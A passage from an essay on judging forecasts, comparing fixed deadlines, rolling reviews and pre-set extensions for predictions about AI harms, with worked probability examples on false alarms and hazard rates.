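Short tests could also teach habits that fail on longer forecasts. *Hurdles* suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-range forecasts but may be a bad one for long-range ones. An AI system trained mainly on three-month questions about institutions would learn to answer No, and might do the same for harms that take years to develop. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each time horizon, which would at least show which horizons lack evidence.

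### Fixed windows, rolling reviews and extensions

A fixed window ends on a set date whatever happens. In a rolling review, the judge reviews the prediction at regular intervals and can change the verdict each time. A pre-set extension adds time under a rule that everyone knew at the start.

A forecasting contest needs fixed windows, preferably with several deadlines for each event. Contestants can't give a sensible probability without knowing the deadline, and an organiser who could move it might favour one side. The rules should also set the reporting period, even if it delays the prizes.

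Rolling reviews suit the release of an AI system because the developer has to keep deciding whether to continue, restrict or withdraw it. The first review can come early enough to catch harms that appear quickly, and later ones can cover harms that take longer to appear. Each review should inform a specific decision. For a model with published weights, the most important reviews come before release, since the developer can't recall the files afterwards.

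More frequent reviews produce more false alarms. If each quarterly review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly signalling a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 34%. The developer can require stronger evidence at each review, but that makes real harms harder to detect. An inexpensive and reversible response, such as closer monitoring, can reasonably require less evidence than withdrawing the system.

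For a historical verdict on whether a warning was right, an extension set in advance works best. Nobody is waiting to act on the answer, so the judge can give slow harms more time. The rule must specify whether the extension gives more time for the event to happen or only for reports of it to arrive. Only extra time for the event changes the prediction. An automatic two-year extension of this kind turns a five-year forecast into a seven-year one, and if the hazard rate is constant, a 20% chance within five years implies about 27% within seven.

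A judge who adds two years only after a No gives the pessimist a second chance that the sceptic doesn't get. It is fairer to judge every prediction after five years, review it after ten whatever the first verdict was, and publish both results. For the 2018 warning that attackers would use AI to find and exploit software flaws, the published results would be "No by February 2023, Yes by February 2028". The second review could also overturn a Yes if investigators later found that AI had played no part in the attack that verdict was based on.
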